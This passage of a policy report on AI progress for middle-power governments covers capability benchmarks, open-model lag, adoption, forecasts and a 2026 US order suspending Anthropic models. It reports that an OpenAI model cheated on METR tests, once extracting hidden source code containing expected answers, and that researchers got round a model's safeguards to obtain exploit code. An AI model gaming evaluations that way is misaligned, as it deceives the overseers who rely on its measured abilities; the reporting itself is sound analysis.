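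With so few hard tasks, a handful can change the result. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but leaving out tasks whose text was public cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Very easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve fell to 50 percent at a longer task length.

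Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, even harder to measure. Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, 71 hours if METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but judged from other tests that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

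So a government can be fairly confident that the horizon has grown enormously since 2023, but much less confident about whether it is now 20 hours or 60. For these errors to explain the growth, GPT-4's horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but its confidence interval spans a factor of about four.

### A broader index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining scores from many tests by different organisations. Its units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between scores are meaningful. In the May 2026 data, the best score rose from 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 143 in December 2024 (o1), a little under 10 points a year. It then rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 13 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which makes the rate since GPT-5 about 16 points a year.

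The index also suggests that progress has sped up since the end of 2024, though by less than METR's shortest doubling time implies. Individual scores are uncertain by several points either way, and most of the tests have answers that a computer can check.

### Work that is hard to check

That last limitation matters because developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but most jobs don't consist of such problems. METR's November update included some tasks that a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote AI as Normal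 Technology, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He says the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people had extrapolated from METR's results.

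This is probably the best evidence against reading METR's horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in offices. But it covers only a few months and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. The tasks also aren't fixed, so if staff give a better model harder work, its success rate may hardly rise even though it is doing more for them.

### How far open models lag

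A country that lost access to American models would fall back on the best model it could download. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three months in its previous estimate. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day.

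The "not clearly better" standard favors open models. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about what the frontier gained in six or seven months at the rates above. Six months is therefore a better estimate of when an open model will be as good as today's best, and four months of when the difference will be hard to detect.

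Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers work harder at raising public scores. And leading American companies sometimes don't release their best models, so the comparison excludes them.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models lag the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take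 an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Both of those Claude models came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match those advances as quickly. CAISI, its American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

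Newer estimates suggest the gap remains. In September, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, its *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months on hacking, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. These tests differ from AISI's, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July, but they make it hard to argue that the gap is closing fast.

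A model several months behind can still do a lot of good or harm. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Such models are also cheap to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

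### What a lag of four months is worth

The same lag costs more when progress is faster. If task length doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can do tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L / D)

The table gives this factor for different lags and for METR's different doubling times.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
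| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 | 10 | 17 |

Suppose the best closed model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of task the best models can do doubled every seven months, a model four months behind could do tasks of about 27 hours, and a national model a year behind could do tasks of 12 hours. If it doubled every 89 days, those figures would fall to about 15 hours and a little over 2.

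The table combines measurements that aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's lag comes from its index and AISI's from hacking tests, while the doubling times come from METR's tasks, where open models might trail by more or less. A ratio of task lengths also doesn't measure relative usefulness, because a tax office, unlike a cyber-defence unit, needs a good model but not the best one.

Still, the comparison shows why "only four months behind" is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if the lag stays constant, the frontier premium could stay modest or grow large, depending on how fast the frontier moves and which tasks matter.

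### Who makes the open models

Nearly all the leading open models are Chinese. In Epoch's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any open model, 152, and the other open models near the top came from Z.ai and DeepSeek. OpenAI has published open models too, but its gpt-oss-120b scored 141, while GPT-5, which it released two days later, scored 150.

These companies are not obliged to keep publishing their models. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Publishing a model helps a company that is behind win users, but may be less attractive to one that has caught up and could charge for access. The Chinese government could also decide that a model good at hacking was too dangerous or too valuable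 to publish.

If releases of open models stopped, a middle power would keep every model it had already downloaded, but those models would fall another month behind the frontier every month. After eight months, a four-month lag would grow to twelve months. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, the open model would go from handling tasks half as long as the frontier model's to tasks an eighth as long. Stored copies therefore give good protection only against short interruptions. They also help only if a country has enough chips to run them, although Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within about a year.

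### How slowly use spreads

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to August 2026. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it quadrupled over the same period. If uptake kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years, though uptake rarely follows a straight line.

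The Bureau counts a firm whose manager drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its production line around AI. It also weights small and large firms equally, so the share of workers in firms that use AI is probably higher than the share of firms that do. The series is good evidence that most firms have not started using AI, but much weaker evidence of how extensively the others use it.

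Official figures from middle powers look similar, though their survey questions differ. Statistics Canada found that 12 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2025, twice the share a year earlier. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 23 percent of businesses were using some form of AI in September 2025, up from 9 percent two years before.

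Microsoft publishes a more comparable estimate, based on use of its own products and adjusted for each country. In January 2026 it estimated that about 39 percent of working-age people in Britain had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 35 percent in Canada, 31 percent in South Korea and 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft sells AI, so it is not a neutral source, and its measure counts people who used a chatbot only once. But if the figures are roughly right, people in these middle powers were at least as likely to have used AI as Americans were, even though the leading developers are in the United States.

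Use can also grow a lot without producing much. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to want it. Programming is also an easy case, because programmers took up AI early and have tools made for them. A hospital or a town council would probably gain less at first, for the same reasons that slowed factory electrification.

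### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies do not face most of these delays when they use their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also said it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so a large increase in the share of work led by AI had not produced an equally large increase in results.

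METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the estimate was 1.9 times, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) in the Argentine outlet Infobae. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

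How much AI contributed to the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous work still contributed little. In informal polls, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for an experiment to finish. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison.

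Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it would help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the investigation.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was at least 1.5 times with one model in September and about 1.7 with a later one. It reached 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A middle power that judges the pace of AI from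 products it can buy may learn of a change some months after it happens.

If AI permanently doubled the pace of research and did nothing more, progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further. Cunningham and his co-authors set the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index, while the estimated gain was 9 percent. If the index rose 15 points in a year, gains of 9 percent a point would compound to make research 3.6 times as productive, and gains of 15 percent a point would make it about 8 times as productive.

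METR's result can't settle whether AI has crossed that threshold, because METR measured the speed of progress, which grows more slowly than productivity when new ideas get harder to find. The result does make it more likely that AI is getting closer. Since November, it has also been harder to dismiss AI's contribution to AI research as mostly a matter of programmers' impressions, at least for the kinds of work a computer can check.

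### Fast models in slow organisations

The uptake figures, the gap between code written and software released, and the models' failures at work that calls for judgement all fit the picture of AI as a normal technology very well. Task length, Epoch's index and the acceleration at Anthropic fit the transformative picture better. The open-model lag of four to seven months fits either, because it would be a nuisance if change is slow and could be a serious weakness if change is fast.

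These results are consistent because they describe different parts of the economy. A model can improve quickly at programming while most firms have no plan for using it. The companies that build AI are a small part of the economy, but they determine how good everyone else's models will be in two years.

Slow uptake is therefore poor evidence against a fast takeoff. A takeoff would begin inside a few companies, and a national survey of firms taken a year before it might look much the same as one taken in the middle of a slow decade. A finance ministry would be mistaken to treat the Canadian or British figures as reassurance that no takeoff is near. A health ministry could make the opposite mistake and expect shorter waiting lists within the year because a model can do a week's programming.

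## Forecasts: how soon experts expect transformative AI and how far they disagree

A survey of firms can't show whether a takeoff is near, so a government has to rely on people's judgement. The median dates in the main forecasts published in 2026 range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that spread arises because forecasters answered different questions, but some would still differ by about twenty years on nearly the same question.

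### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May by a large panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

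The AI Futures Project is a small group known for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that it published in April 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An update in August moved the dates slightly earlier.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collects forecasts on two AI systems. The "weakly general" one has to pass a short conversation test, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to control a robot that can assemble a model car.

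AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It released its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

| Forecasters | Date of answers | What would have to exist | Median date |
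|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
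| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. On the same assumption, the experts give a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. After including the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, their answers imply a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s.

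A newer poll produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an early October survey of 103 researchers by the trade publication Cybernews. About 22 percent said AGI already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. But AGI in this poll meant only a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much less demanding than beating top professionals in every desk job. The sample was also small, and just over half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

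### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording matters. A job is a set of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every job. Yet the researchers' median date for jobs was 56 years later than their median date for tasks, and the survey report describes the reason as unclear. A similar gap appeared in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the 2023 gap at more than 69 years. By comparison, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder and the panel's date for AGI are 22 years apart.

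Those two forecasts are about different things, since an AI could replace programmers long before it could replace lawyers. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is at least as hard to achieve as the panel's AGI, although the panel adds a limit on cost and a vote. In the comments on the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for such an AI was less than two and a half years away. That puts it around the start of 2029 at the latest, at least two decades before the panel's even-odds date, so most of the gap must come from real disagreement rather than different definitions.

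Some of the disagreement depends on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that over half of the company's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5 percent of American workers.

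It's hard to know how to correct for this. Anthropic's staff have seen models that outsiders haven't, but many of them probably joined because they already expected AI to matter enormously, and most have a financial interest in its success. AI Impacts, by contrast, probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

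### How the fastest forecasts work

The August update gives a simple version of the calculation behind the AI Futures dates. It starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now, thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing his assumptions one at a time gives different dates:

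| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo takes his lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study that measured uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated it. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually good model. Even if AI hardly helps programmers today, the forecast date is only two years later, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether the trend continues than on the current uplift. If uplift stalled at 5, for example because people still had to check the code, the calculation would give no date.

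Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer, which he finds striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the assumptions for all three methods, and the forecasters admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thinks the model is too confident. It gives a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, while he puts the chances at 60 and 80 percent.

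The dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. A government that expects regulation or a voluntary pause by AI companies should expect later dates.

### Takeoff speed

Very few surveys ask how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked whether AI could make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8 percent. In scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18 percent.

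Six years of progress in two years would be three times the earlier pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, with an upper limit of three times. The comparison is rough, because METR studied one company on well-defined tasks and used a different base period. Still, such a pace, which superforecasters considered quite unlikely, no longer looks remote.

Prominent figures in AI also take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But this is weak evidence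 of how likely an explosion is, since people can take a danger seriously without thinking it probable.

The AI Futures forecasters now expect a somewhat slower takeoff than before. In their new forecasting model, a company must train a new AI before it benefits from a better training method, instead of benefiting immediately, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead worries that the model still omits other delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes the step from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts take at least six months. He also thinks the model underestimates how much AI would speed up chip design and production, and that this speedup would make it quite unlikely for the step to take more than five years.

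### Economic growth

Economists expect far less from AI than these dates might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people in AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy with and without assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches their current cost and reliability, and completes research in months or days that now takes years.

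| Forecasters | Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. They thought that even if it happened, the American economy would be only about 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. The reason they gave most often was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, had spread slowly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

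If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a middle power that gets this boost ten years late would end up about 10 percent poorer than without the delay. In the model where growth reaches 18 percent a year, the same delay would leave it about 80 percent poorer.

The economists are uncertain, though, with a median 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1 to 7 percent for annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and his colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Even the "slow" scenario is fairly ambitious, with AI handling half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Respondents who expected less than that had no scenario to choose.

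Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive. Sacher and colleagues' findings point the other way. Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than American workers do, but the link between how much of their own job people expect AI to do and how much unemployment they predict is very similar in both groups. Both results could be right, because one survey covers economists and growth while the other covers workers and jobs. It is also possible that some economists, asked to assume AI that surpasses people at most things, pictured something weaker, so their doubts about AI's abilities were recorded as doubts about its economic effects.

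### Track records

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, since by most definitions it hasn't yet. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions that can now be checked against what happened.

The expert panel seems to have underestimated the pace of AI progress in one recent forecast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If the task length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2026, though METR's measurements are unreliable for longer tasks.

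It isn't obvious that a government should defer to specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with outcomes by mid-2025 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

AI researchers have also moved their dates earlier in each survey since 2016. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If forecasters were using all the evidence they had, they would move their dates later about as often as earlier. Moving them earlier every time suggests that they react too little to new evidence, so 2042 may still be too late. Three changes don't prove this, and different people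 answered each time.

AI has progressed more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. The AI Futures Project, which compares the scenario with events, estimated in April that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as described. In August, after removing some predictions and adding others, it estimated 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's claim that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind has held up well. But the Chinese government has not merged the country's corporate AI projects as the scenario described, and the public pays less attention to AI than predicted, according to the survey the forecasters chose to measure this.

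The group's dates have moved in both directions. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder, was 2030 when AI 2027 came out. His model at the time gave December 2028, but he distrusted it and now thinks he was right to. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to press reports about their changing dates by showing, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that their medians had shifted gradually. Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had become better at programming faster than he expected.

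The panel probably underestimated how fast AI would improve on METR's tasks, while AI 2027 overestimated how fast governments and the public would react. A government that corrected for both errors would expect capable AI sooner than the panel does and a slower response to it than AI 2027 describes.

### A range of dates, and a missing question

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a median year. Its example, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, is a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Two dates are less memorable than one, but much harder for a minister to mistake for a deadline.

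One person's forecast can span nearly as wide a range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He separately forecasts how long it would then take for AI to actually do half of those jobs, with a 25 percent chance of less than three years and a 50 percent chance of less than ten. A government needs both forecasts, because the first matters for security and AI research, and the second for most of the economy.

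A government that gave equal weight to Alexander and to the panel's experts, ignoring the differences in their definitions, would put the chance of something like AGI by 2039 at about 40 percent, and the chance that it comes after 2050 or never at about the same. Other weightings are possible, but bringing either number close to zero would require a lot of confidence in one set of forecasters.

These surveys also don't cover how the gains would divide between the countries that build AI and those that adopt it, which is what a middle power most needs to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) lists security and geopolitics among its panel's recent subjects, but the questions about dates don't cover who would own the AI. Karger and colleagues asked only about the United States. The economists they surveyed expect that with rapid progress, workers'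 share of American output would fall from about 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050, and people in AI companies and AI policy expect it to fall to 40 percent. If workers' share fell by a similar amount in Korea, it would matter a great deal to the country whether the money went to Korean or American shareholders.

The method Karger and his colleagues used would work for this question too. A ministry could describe rapid AI progress to a panel and ask it to forecast Korea's income in 2050 under three conditions: if Korea had bought all its AI from abroad, if it had also built a model a year behind the best, and if it had lost access to foreign AI in 2030. The answers would be rough, but the difference between the first two would be a direct estimate of what a national model is worth.

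## The June 2026 suspension of access to American models and how governments responded

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Several middle powers had plans that relied on buying such models, so the order tested those plans as well as Anthropic.

### What governments expected before June

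British ministers expected fast progress. In a speech at RUSI on 28 April, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, technology secretary Liz Kendall (2026) said that the abilities of AI models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. If that continued, by the end of 2027 AI would finish in hours what takes software engineers weeks. Her doubling time is close to several published estimates, so the government's view of AI progress was up to date.

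She did not conclude that Britain should train a frontier model. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release about the speech, described sovereignty as a matter of leverage. The government would back a few things that Britain does better than anyone else and make them "so crucial that we can never be cut out". It would keep using the best foreign technology, and it promised a plan for AI hardware. This approach works only if a supplier considers what it would lose before cutting Britain off.

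Most of the money came from American companies, which committed £31 billion to British AI infrastructure under the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025, described in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. The deal included a data-centre project by OpenAI, Nvidia and the British firm Nscale. The government's own Sovereign AI fund has up to £500 million, about a sixtieth as much. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, said at the fund's launch on 16 April that Britain had to be an AI maker as well as a taker. But the fund buys stakes in young companies, and £500 million is a small fraction of the cost of one large AI data centre.

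American data centres on British soil don't protect Britain from an order that covers a model wherever it runs, unless Britain has another model to run on them.

Canada, Japan and South Korea had also begun to support AI at home. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 set aside up to C$2 billion over five years, mainly for data centres and supercomputers. Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote both the development and the use of AI. South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, aiming for 95 percent of the performance of the leading models. Korea's target is the most explicit about foreign models, but it is harder to keep meeting than to reach once, because the gap widens whenever a leading company releases a better model. These commitments are weak evidence of how fast officials thought AI would improve, since a government might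 buy a supercomputer whether it expected transformative AI in 2029 or in 2060.

There is better evidence on how closely European officials were following AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study reissued in May 2026, judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and examined whether European governments were equipped to anticipate it. It found Britain well ahead. By one informed estimate, at least 300 people at AISI and its parent department worked on AI policy or on tracking AI progress. The EU's AI Office serves the whole union but started with €46 million, less than half of AISI's first budget, and has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany had no institute comparable to AISI.

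Leaders on the Continent may have expected fast progress. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that it now expected this in 2026. But a leader can say this without having the staff to check it or plan for it. The study measures staff, budgets and legal powers. It suggests that few officials outside Britain could test their beliefs about AI, but it can't show whether officials in any country held the right beliefs.

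Negele and colleagues also list broad access to American models for testing among Britain's advantages. That access depended on American consent, which mattered in September.

### Who could use Mythos before the order

Access to the best models was already uneven in April, by Anthropic's own choice. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

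The EU's institutions waited eight weeks for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to use it. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the project. The new countries included Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical.

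Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. If this one developer's guess was right, a country without access might have waited roughly that long for a substitute, while organisations elsewhere were already repairing their software.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models.

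Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in cyber-defence. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not explain the danger in specific terms.

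Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Late that night, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Anthropic's other models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, the US order was the first export control on particular AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and the equipment used to make them.

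The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But if the company's tests are right, foreigners could already get almost everything the order withheld from other sources.

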